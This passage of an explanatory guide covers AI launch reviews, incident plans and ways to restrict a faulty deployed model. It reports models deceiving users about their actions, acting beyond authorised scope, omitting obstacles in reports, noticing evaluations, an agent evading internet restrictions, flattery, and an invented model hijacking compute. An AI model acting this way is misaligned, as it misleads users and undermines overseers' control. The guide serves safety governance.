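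A company should be able to correct a bad threshold, but a threshold loses much of its value if the company can change it shortly before a model would cross it. The date and reason for each change therefore matter. All these rules concern catastrophes, so a developer needs separate launch rules for models that flatter people or delete their files.

### From launch review to full release

At the launch review, senior staff see all the test results together and decide whether to release the model. They have far more evidence than the people who chose the training signals, but stopping may now mean missing an announced date or letting a competitor launch first.

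Anthropic faced this choice in February 2025, shortly before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that members of the safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, causing a delay he called "painful". After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

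Calling the delay unnecessary in hindsight would be outcome bias, because Amodei did not know the results of the tests when he ordered them. The harm he was worried about was enormous, and the tests took less than a week.

During a staged rollout, the product and engineering teams usually decide how quickly to widen access. They can see for the first time how ordinary users behave with the new version, but they also expose a small number of people to any fault. A staged rollout works best when a fault appears quickly and affects something the developer measures. A model that slowly makes some users dependent on it could pass through a one-week stage with excellent ratings.

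A developer can also release a model's abilities in stages. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra widely but offer its advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more people doing defensive work. This way, OpenAI could hold back one risky use without withholding the whole model.

The last decision is whether to open the model to everyone. The same executives who approved the launch usually make it, and they can now use the results of the limited rollout. If they wait until after general release to stop, they have to withdraw a model that people have started to rely on, and they can't withdraw an open-weight model at all.

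### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The decision is the best public example of a developer stopping a launch because of how a model behaved rather than how much dangerous knowledge it had.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions and stay within what users had authorised in OpenAI's evaluations, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview republished by Mint, that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside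 tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

GPT-6.1 Astra was better in other respects. It could complete harder tasks from start to finish without human help, it wrote better, and it was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up too early. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to carry on "even when it hits friction". The improvement and the fault may therefore have had the same cause. If training rewards a model for getting past obstacles, the model may treat the need to ask permission as another obstacle. OpenAI did not claim to know this and said it would look for the root cause.

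According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later GPT-6 models and to apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. The base model is the product of the first, broad stage of training, so the cancellation discarded only part of the work. The cancellation was separate from OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, which it had announced the week before, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

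Researchers welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, a complex systems researcher at City St George's, University of London, finds it odd that anyone debates the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He adds that OpenAI has not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Jain's published remarks include no scores and no indication of whether OpenAI chose its standard for release before it saw the results.

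That gap became more important when OpenAI released the next version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, just over seven weeks after the cancellation. Users therefore got a better Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than the planned October launch. In the meantime, OpenAI went ahead with other GPT-6.1 models. It published the safety report for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

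GPT-6.2 Astra also had a reporting problem. Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reports on its work. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. These omissions resemble one of the two faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was lying about its actions. Omitting an obstacle is not necessarily as bad, though, and OpenAI may have measured the two faults with different tests. GPT-6.2 may be much better than the cancelled model and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had refused to accept in September. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published all three models' scores on the same tests.

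Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the problem in place. The card gives some reason to worry about this, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz argues that if newer models notice tests more often, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but more signs of recognition do not show that the model behaved better because it noticed it was being tested.

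### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

According to Scripps News, Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. He wrote that the setbacks had caused "costly delays". Anthropic had become a listed company 11 days earlier, so it now had public shareholders to answer to. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches more specifically to safeguards that were not strong enough to prevent misuse.

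Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects and to set up computers that better protect its models' weights from theft. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models to develop their successors, which would give staff time to find faults before a model can pass them on.

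Delaying the training takes up time before Anthropic has a model that anyone could examine or sell, while pausing releases holds back finished models it has already paid to develop. Press accounts of the essay mention no test that a model must pass before general releases resume, so it is unclear what would end the pause.

According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic argued earlier in 2026 that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would fall behind while its competitors continued. This is a stronger objection to delaying training than to withholding a faulty model. Withholding a model that deletes people's files protects the company's customers from that model whatever its competitors do, but the benefit to everyone else of slowing research for six weeks depends partly on whether other companies slow down too.

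Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft and argues that an outside regulator should also be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail high safety standards. This would help with models like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults appeared in tests, but less with a model that passes every test and only seems wrong to a few experienced people.

### How much a vague warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer might weigh such a warning. Suppose that 5% of its updates are seriously faulty. Its testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. A/B tests please users for 80% of the faulty updates and 90% of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 updates, the developer would see:

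| | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Testers object | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| Testers object, but users are pleased | 48 | 171 | 22% |
| Testers do not object, and users are pleased | 32 | 1,539 | 2% |

An objection raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 24%. A good A/B result then lowers it only to about 22%, because faulty updates please users almost as often as sound ones. The objection is therefore far more informative than the A/B result, although a launch manager might reasonably feel that the two cancel out.

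If the developer holds back all 219 updates that testers dislike and users like, it avoids 48 faulty launches and causes 171 needless delays. Holding the release is therefore right if a faulty launch does more than about 3.6 times (171/48) as much harm as a needless delay. When the testers have no objection, a faulty launch would have to do about 48 times as much harm as a needless delay to justify holding the release.

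A delay can make sense even when the chance of a fault is below half. For an update that will reach hundreds of millions of people, a faulty launch could easily do more than four times as much harm as another week with the old version. A manager who launches anyway will avoid a fault 78% of the time, and may wrongly conclude that the testers worry too much.

The calculation assumes that staff find every fault during the delay. If they find only half, the developer avoids 24 faulty launches and delays 195 updates for nothing, so a faulty launch has to do about 8 times as much harm as a useless delay for the policy to be worthwhile. What staff do during the delay therefore matters as much as the decision to delay.

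It also assumes that users are slightly less pleased with faulty updates. If the fault is flattery, they may be more pleased. If users in A/B tests liked 95% of the faulty updates, a good result would raise the chance of a fault from 24% to 25%. A developer that suspects flattery should therefore not treat users' approval as evidence against it.

### Does this give every tester a veto?

One objection to stopping a release over vague doubts is that any tester could then block any release. Testers don't bear the consequences of a delay, and delaying a sound update withholds improvements, sometimes including fixes for faults that are hurting people now.

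The numbers support this objection if one complaint is enough to block an update. Suppose ten testers work independently, and each complains about 60% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones. The developer would then hold back about 65% of its sound updates, and an update with at least one complaint would have only about a 7% chance of being faulty.

A developer can avoid this by requiring several objections before holding an update. If at least three of the ten testers must object, they stop only 7% of the sound updates and still catch almost 99% of the faulty ones, and the chance that a held update is faulty rises to 43%. Real testers would do worse, because they talk to one another and share blind spots. They can influence one another less by writing down their views separately before discussing them.

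An objection can also lead to a short, compulsory delay instead of a veto. Over three days, for example, the testers could collect the conversations that bothered them, and engineers could turn these into a test. Suppose that test fails 80% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones. For an update that testers dislike and users like, a failure raises the chance of a fault from 22% to 69%, and a pass lowers it to 6%. The launch manager still makes the decision, but with a test result as well as the testers' impressions.

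When testers sense a problem with a model, the developer has to delay the launch before they can give clear examples, so that they have time to work out what is bothering them. A rule that required clear examples first would not have delayed the GPT-4o update, at least on OpenAI's account of what its testers reported.

A product team can wait out a compulsory three-day delay and launch anyway. Testers may also stop objecting if colleagues blame them for every missed date. A developer can make both problems less likely by having the launch manager answer each objection in writing, and by checking a few months later which objections were justified. Testers who object to everything and managers who keep overruling justified objections will soon have poor records.

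An update that repairs a security hole attackers are already using should not wait, even if it gives the model a slightly odd tone, because three more days without the repair could do more damage than the tone would. The developer can often release the repair separately and hold back the rest.

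## What should an incident plan settle in advance?

An incident plan settles in advance who does what. Some faulty models will pass the launch review, and the people on duty when complaints arrive may have only a few hours to decide what to do. The executives who approved the model may be asleep, and the people on duty may never have met the engineers who trained it.

### The four phases

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their framework from a computer security incident guide by NIST, the US government's standards institute. They divide the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

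During preparation, staff write threat models that trace each possible catastrophe to specific weaknesses, such as a disloyal employee or a flaw in login checks. They set the thresholds that trigger a response, build tools for restricting the model and agree on fallbacks with customers. They also write the response plan and train people to use it. The response team should include engineers, lawyers, communications staff and outside experts.

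Monitoring means collecting signs of trouble from the released model's inputs and outputs, repeated evaluations of the model, users' reports, outside researchers and the news. Analysts then classify each alert as a real incident, a known harmless activity (such as a planned security test) or a false alarm. They rank the real incidents by expected impact and report the serious ones to managers.

In the execution phase, the team estimates the severity, alerts government agencies and other developers who may have the same problem, and restricts the model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the underlying fault. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, disabling the account contains the incident. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but it is still worthwhile to remove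 the model's ability to help with such designs, so that the next person can't use it.

Recovery begins with a decision on whether the model should return to service. The developer tests the repaired model, preferably with outsiders, and someone authorises its release. Customers get an explanation and perhaps a refund. The after-action review is meant to find the root cause and explain why the original threat models missed it.

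O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving most of this work to a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems around the clock. Such a team is a sensible choice for handling attacks and hacking, but less so for a model that flatters people, because security analysts have no particular training in recognising flattery. A developer that puts this team in charge should also have someone on call who knows the written standards for the model's behaviour.

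### Triggers and severity levels

A trigger is a result or event that obliges someone to act. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or to design a harmless organism by similar methods. The company then calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model. The second condition is more useful, because evidence of a finished pathogen may come too late.

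Setting a complaint threshold for investigations means trading false alarms against delay. Suppose the company behind the email assistant normally averages two complaints a day about deleted messages. If six complaints in a day trigger an investigation, chance alone will trigger one about every two months. If a fault doubles the complaint rate, an investigation will start after about five days on average. Raising the threshold to eight complaints cuts false alarms to about one every two and a half years, but increases the average wait to about 20 days.

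O'Brien and colleagues recommend low thresholds for mild responses and high ones for drastic responses such as a shutdown. For example, six complaints could prompt an engineer to read the conversations, while switching off a feature would require stronger evidence. Too many false alarms are dangerous because people learn to ignore alarms.

A trigger can also miss some of the harm. In another invented case, a model starts giving wrong answers between 1 and 2 a.m. About 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the request, and within another hour the share reaches about 30%. The company has set an automatic limit that cuts off most customers when unsatisfactory ratings reach 3%. But only about a tenth of the faulty answers go to people who can rate them, and the rest go straight into other software. If the company measures the ratings as a share of all answers, the faults in the first hour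 produce a rate of at most 1.5%, and the limit takes effect only when nearly a third of all answers are wrong. A second trigger based on errors in customers' software might have caught the fault sooner.

Severity levels determine how fast people must act and who needs to know. For the email assistant, the company might use these:

- **Severe:** someone has permanently lost something important, or could do so before the next working day.
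- **Serious:** the assistant has broken a hard rule, but staff can undo the damage.
- **Minor:** the assistant is annoying or breaks a default, such as its usual tone.

A single deletion can be severe, so the severity level should not depend only on how many people complain. When staff are unsure, they should start with the higher level, because they can easily lower it the next morning. The plan also needs a general rule for behaviour that nobody foresaw. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for this case too, with generic severity thresholds and temporary restrictions to use while they investigate.

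### Who may withdraw a model at night?

In the night-time case, the automatic limit leaves a few essential customers connected. The team on duty studies their requests and concludes by 5 a.m. that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team leader checks the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone, because the risk is high, the problem is large and the cause is unknown.

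It later turns out that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power. There was no outside intruder, but the team was right to shut the model down. A rule requiring the team to establish the cause first would have left the model running during the investigation.

O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways of sharing this power, but do not prescribe who should hold it. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull an Andon cord to stop production. Amazon lets customer service agents flag or withdraw a product after reports of defects. In drug trials, either the company or an independent safety board can call a pause when a participant falls ill, but regulators review the board's recommendation before the trial restarts. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 vaccine trials.

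Drug trials are the best example for AI developers to follow because stopping a trial is easier than restarting it. But if stopping a model is just as easy, a nervous junior employee could needlessly cut off a hospital or an emergency service. A company can reduce this risk by letting one person on duty, acting alone, impose only restrictions that are easy to reverse, and by requiring a senior manager to review them within a few hours. The plan must also specify what happens if the manager does not respond, because a restriction that lapses automatically could put a dangerous model back into use.

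Commercial staff will sometimes object to a restriction, and they may know things the response team does not, such as which customers would suffer most. The team should listen to them, but an objection should not delay the restriction. The plan can name one executive who may overrule the team, and require that person to write down the reason before service resumes.

If a company has promised customers that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, it has a financial reason to restore a faulty model early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts include exceptions for extreme cases, and suggest agreeing on refunds before deployment so that their cost does not discourage anyone from acting.

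### Evidence, messages and fallbacks

A plan should say what evidence staff must save, how long they must keep it and who may approve access to private conversations. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report the timeline of a serious incident, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute. They must keep the related documents for at least five years. A company that deletes its logs every month may find that it has nothing to put in the report, especially if the harm develops slowly. (The plan should also list the deadlines for telling authorities.)

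Users should hear from one named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers first, such as developers of mental health apps, then explaining the problem to other businesses and individual subscribers. The first message can say what users should do now and when the next update will come, even if nobody knows the cause. It should not include a guess about the scale of the problem, which may look much worse a week later, as happened with the misdirected Claude requests in 2025.

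Customers also need a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and writing the arrangement into the contract. Each of these can fail. The earlier model may have the same fault, as it did after the GPT-4o rollback, so a developer should test for that before switching. A business that has dismissed its human operators cannot bring them back at an hour's notice. For a few uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

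### What developers have published

California's frontier AI law requires major developers to publish frameworks that include how they will respond to dangerous incidents. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law lets each company choose its standards and methods but requires it to follow whatever it publishes. This gives companies a reason to promise little. The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outline a process but give few of the details staff would need to handle an incident at night.

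OpenAI describes the most steps. Its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan has procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers its response to safety incidents. The company treats that framework as its means of complying with the law and keeps a separate voluntary policy.

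An earlier version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a commitment to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". None of the eight governance measures in version 3.4 (2026) is an incident procedure, though Anthropic may simply have moved the subject to the compliance framework. The current policy does protect staff who report breaches of it. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not answer to the official in charge of the policy. These protections could help if someone tried to suppress a warning for commercial reasons.

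Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "response plan" differently. Google makes such a plan when tests suggest that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability, which could happen before anything has gone wrong.

| Company | What it states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Response teams establish the root cause, scope and impact. | Its framework does not give the severity levels or time limits, or say who may withdraw a model. |
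| Anthropic | A separate compliance framework covers incident response. Staff have an emergency alerting system, and users have an address for safety reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on deployment. | Its voluntary policy has no incident procedure among its governance measures. |
| Google | Its monitoring after release covers detecting, responding to and reporting incidents. Lessons from incidents can change its written case that a model is safe. It has escalation procedures. | Its framework does not name an incident plan, give severity levels or say who may withdraw a model. |

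Anthropic describes the emergency alerting system on the transparency page where it reports on its voluntary commitments. Meta, Microsoft and xAI are also among the 12 companies on METR's list of published safety policies, but a company that publishes a safety policy has not necessarily published an incident plan. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that preparation had helped to cut red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after users reported bad behaviour.

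Developers could publish the job title of the person who may withdraw a model at night and the number of hours allowed for a first response. Outsiders could then check whether developers had kept to both, and an attacker would learn little from them. Developers do have good reason to keep some details secret, such as the exact triggers, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them.

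### What security guidance adds

In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide that O'Brien and colleagues used. The new edition, SP 800-61 Revision 3, organizes its advice by the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework instead of the old cycle of phases. Three of these functions (govern, identify and protect) cover preparation, and the other three (detect, respond and recover) cover the incident itself.

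The biggest practical difference is when people learn from an incident. In the older cycle, lessons came mainly at the end. NIST now advises organisations to share lessons as soon as staff find them, because recovery can take weeks or months. AI developers have another reason to do this because they may start training the next model while still investigating the last one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 and the goblins.

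The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founding members include Anthropic, published an AI Incident Response Framework in 2025. It adapts security practice to attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. It also covers records that an ordinary security team might not keep, including prompts and the model's use of tools. These records would be just as useful for investigating why an assistant deleted a folder when no attacker was involved.

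Other parts of security practice fit faulty models less well, including those that assume an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes delay their response to avoid alerting an intruder, which gives the team time to learn who the intruder is and what they want. With a faulty model, there is no intruder to deceive, and users keep receiving bad answers while the team watches.

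An incident may also have no clear start. A security team can often find the first unauthorised login, but the complaints about Claude in August 2025 didn't give Anthropic such a definite starting point. The plan's deadlines should therefore run from a recorded event, such as the first complaint, so that people know when they expire.

Finally, there may be no patch. A software company can often correct a few lines of code and send everyone the fix, but repairing a model may require more training, which can fail or cause new faults, and the team may have to keep a restriction in place for weeks. Software companies warn their customers and suppliers about a flaw. An AI developer may have the more awkward task of warning its competitors, whose models could have the same weakness.

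### A playbook for the email assistant

The following invented playbook covers one type of incident, in which the assistant permanently deletes something without permission. All time limits start at the first complaint.

| Time limit | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Support agent | Sends the conversation, time and model version to the duty engineer |
| 3 hours | Duty engineer | Saves the logs and current settings, looks for similar deletions and sets a provisional severity level |
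| 4 hours | Duty lead | If the level is severe, switches off deletion for all users without seeking permission, and calls the head of safety |
| 8 hours | Communications lead | Tells customers what is switched off, how to check for missing messages and when to expect the next update |
| 24 hours | Head of safety | Confirms or changes the level, appoints an investigator and asks the lawyers whom the company must notify |
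| 5 days | Investigator | Reports whether the team has reproduced the fault and what it has ruled out |
| Before deletion returns | Heads of safety and product | Both approve the repair after it passes a test, then restore deletion to a small share of users first |
| 30 days | A reviewer who did not approve the launch | Completes the post-incident review, with an owner and a deadline for each change |
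| 90 days | The same reviewer | Checks that the changes work and closes the incident, or keeps it open |

Suppose a customer complains at 10 p.m. on a Friday that the assistant has deleted the only copy of a contract. By 1 a.m. the duty engineer has found two similar deletions at other companies. The duty lead switches off deletion at 1.30 a.m. and wakes the head of safety. On Saturday morning the sales director objects, because a demonstration for an important customer is scheduled for Monday. Deletion stays off, and the sales team has two days to prepare a demonstration without it.

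The repaired assistant has to pass a test that the company chose before the incident, such as making no unauthorised deletions in 3,000 requests. If its true rate were one in 1,000, it would pass only about 5% of the time. If the model never becomes reliable enough to pass, the engineers can change the mail program so that it asks the user to confirm every permanent deletion, whatever the assistant does. The review should then record that this fixed the product but not the model, in case someone later connects the same model to a program without this check.

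### How to run a premortem

A premortem helps a team find what its plan has missed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method, which takes about an hour. It works best before the company announces a launch date, while changes are still easy to make.

The leader tells the team to imagine that the launch has already failed badly. For the email assistant, the leader might say that six months have passed, the company has withdrawn the product, and customers are suing. Everyone then spends several minutes alone, writing down reasons for the failure.

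The leader goes round the room and asks each person for one reason at a time until the lists run out. Nobody argues yet about whether a reason is likely. A support agent might write that customers complained but agents couldn't reach an engineer at weekends. An engineer might write that the test mailboxes contained nothing worth keeping.

The team then chooses the most worrying reasons and assigns someone a task to address each one. The support agent's reason leads to a weekend telephone number, and the engineer's leads to a new set of test mailboxes. Asking people to assume the failure has happened makes doubts easier to voice, because finding flaws is now what they have been asked to do and no longer looks disloyal. But a team can list only the failures it can imagine, so a short list does not mean the launch is safe.

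### How to run a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan talk through an invented incident together, without touching the real system. A facilitator writes the scenario beforehand and reveals it in stages, and observers take notes. Two or three hours is usually enough, with several hours of the imagined incident passing between stages.

The facilitator should choose a scenario that tests the weakest parts of the plan. An exercise on the email assistant could begin with one complaint at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. At the next stage, the duty lead cannot reach the head of safety, who is on a flight. A hospital calls to say its staff use the assistant to sort referrals and cannot manage without it. A journalist asks how many people have lost messages, and the engineers discover that the earlier version everyone had expected to restore also deletes messages.

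At each stage, participants have to say what they would do, who would do it and which part of the plan allows it. Observers record how long each decision takes, where people disagree about who is in charge, and small practical failures, such as an outdated phone number or a login that only one employee has. The facilitator should stop participants from assuming that a difficulty has been resolved, for example by declaring that the engineers would have found the cause by then.

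Afterwards, the group discusses what went wrong while people still remember it, and assigns each correction to someone. The usual leader should sometimes sit out so that the deputy has to decide. A discussion cannot show whether the switch that disables deletion works, so engineers need to test it separately, on a copy of the system or at a quiet hour.

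## What can a developer do once a faulty model is in use?

An incident plan can name who may restrict a faulty model, but that person still has to choose how. O'Brien and colleagues call the options deployment corrections and sort them into five kinds: limiting who may use the model, limiting how often they may use it, limiting what it can do, limiting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. They had catastrophes in mind, but most of these measures also suit smaller faults. A developer can also change how the model behaves by editing its system prompt, returning to an earlier version or retraining it.

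### From blocking one user to shutting the model down

The table applies to a developer that runs the model on computers it controls and has built the necessary tools in advance. The times are rough estimates.

| Correction | How fast it acts | What it fixes | What it leaves in place | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Minutes | Misuse by people the developer can identify | The fault, which others can still exploit | People the developer blocks by mistake |
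| Limits on frequency | Minutes | The speed and scale of misuse | Any harm that takes only a few requests | Heavy users, including businesses |
| Limits on capabilities | Minutes to switch off a feature | Harm that depends on that feature | The same tendency in other features | Customers whose products need the feature |
| Limits on uses | Minutes to disconnect a tool, weeks to enforce a policy | Harm in one high-risk setting | The fault everywhere else | Customers in that setting |
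| Output filter | Minutes if it exists, days or weeks if not | Answers of a kind it can recognise | The model's ability to produce them | People with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| System prompt change | Minutes to hours | Part of the behaviour | What the model learned in training | Few people, unless the new wording causes another fault |
| Rollback | Hours to a day or more | Faults that the update introduced | Faults that the earlier version shares | People who benefited from the update |
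| Retraining | Weeks or months | The learned behaviour, if it works | Anything the engineers have not diagnosed | People who have to wait for it |
| Shutdown | Minutes to hours | Further harm through the developer's service | Harm already done | Everyone who relies on the model |

A developer can restrict access for some users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer can also prepare a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who keep their access when everyone else loses it.

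Limiting how often customers can use a model helps against harms that take many requests, such as producing misinformation in bulk. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case of AI agents that destabilise a government, the company brings back its old hourly limit for all but essential customers and keeps it for several months while it tracks down the people responsible. Such a limit would do little about a model that flatters users, because one bad answer about medication can be enough to hurt someone.

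To limit capabilities, a developer can stop customers from training their own variants of the model, or shorten its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a shorter window makes any prompt over the new limit fail, which could break a customer's product. In the email assistant example, switching off deletion would protect people's contracts, but the model would still be prone to acting without permission and might next send a message that nobody had approved.

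Output filters cause trouble when they catch too much. *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes how Fable 5 came with classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic. They passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. But Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. It had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, and developers found it within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

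Anthropic built these safeguards before launch, but a filter added during an incident would have the same drawbacks. A hidden filter also makes diagnosis harder, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is faulty or the developer has restricted it.

A developer can also send only the risky conversations to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) includes these switches among the disputes that contributed to a campaign to keep GPT-4o. Switching affects far fewer conversations than withdrawing a model, but it can change the manner of the replies just when a user is most upset.

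Editing the system prompt is often the fastest way to reduce a fault that affects every user. Willison compared GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after OpenAI's first fix for the model's flattery in April 2025. The earlier prompt had told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", which could easily encourage agreement. The new prompt did not change the model's weights, so OpenAI still had to roll back the model.

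A rollback is slower, and some users may get the old version back before others. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that free users already had the old version back while paying users were still waiting.

Retraining is the only one of these measures that can change what the model has learned. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Even successful retraining may leave a dangerous ability in the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers but does not remove its ability to produce them, so a determined user may still find a way to get them.

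Shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from sale, disconnecting the computers that run it, or destroying the weights. Anthropic's recent suspension of Fable 5 shows how fast a large developer can withdraw a model, although the company was obeying a government order, not responding to a fault it had found. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after launch. aicentral reports that by 9.59 p.m. requests to Fable 5 produced an error message directing users to Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

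### A rule for choosing

The choice of correction should depend on how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is. If people are suffering serious, irreversible harm, the developer should use the fastest correction that is sure to stop it, even if that inconveniences many others. If the harm is mild or easy to repair, the developer should use the narrowest correction that clearly helps. The spread of the harm determines how many people the correction has to cover.

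| | A few users or one feature | The whole service |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild, or easy to undo** | Warn the users, or change the feature's instructions | Edit the system prompt, and roll back if that is not enough |
| **Severe and hard to undo** | Block the accounts or switch off the feature at once | Shut the model down, then restore an earlier version once it passes a test for the same fault |

If two corrections would work equally well, the developer should choose the one that is easier to reverse. Some faults develop too fast for anyone to consult a rule, so the developer has to set an automatic limit beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

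One of their invented cases belongs in the bottom right of the table. Attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them, and obtain instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The developer considers leaving approved customers connected, but cuts off everyone because it concludes that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

The right response to the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is harder to determine. Most of the flattery was merely annoying, which would justify OpenAI's decision to change the prompt and then roll back the update. But the model also endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, and if such answers had been common, shutting the model down might have been right. Sending conversations about health to another model would have been a good compromise, but only if OpenAI already had a reliable way to recognise them.

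### How many conversations does a fault affect?

All the numbers in this example are invented. A service handles one million conversations an hour, and a new version gives bad answers in 2% of them, which is 20,000 an hour. Staff take 60 hours to detect the fault, and the rollback takes another 24. The total is 20,000 × (60 + 24) = 1.68 million affected conversations.

| Response | Affected before detection | Affected after detection | Total |
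|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback only | 1,200,000 | 480,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Prompt change at hour 60 that halves the rate until the rollback is complete | 1,200,000 | 240,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Release to 5% of users, stopped at hour 60 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

The prompt change spares 240,000 conversations. Detecting the fault in 30 hours instead of 60 would spare 600,000, so this developer would gain more from better monitoring than from a faster remedy. The calculation slightly overstates the damage because it assumes nobody gets the old version back until the rollback is complete. If users returned to it at a steady rate over the 24 hours, a rollback alone would also bring the total to about 1.44 million.

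The limited release's large advantage in the table over anything the developer can do afterwards depends on staff still noticing the fault after 60 hours. With fewer users, they may take much longer. Suppose staff find faults only through complaints, and it takes 1.2 million bad conversations to produce enough complaints to convince them. At 5% of users, the fault affects 1,000 conversations an hour, so detection takes 1,200 hours, or 50 days. By then the fault has affected as many conversations as it would have in a full release before staff noticed. The limited release is then better only because stopping it is quicker and affects fewer people.

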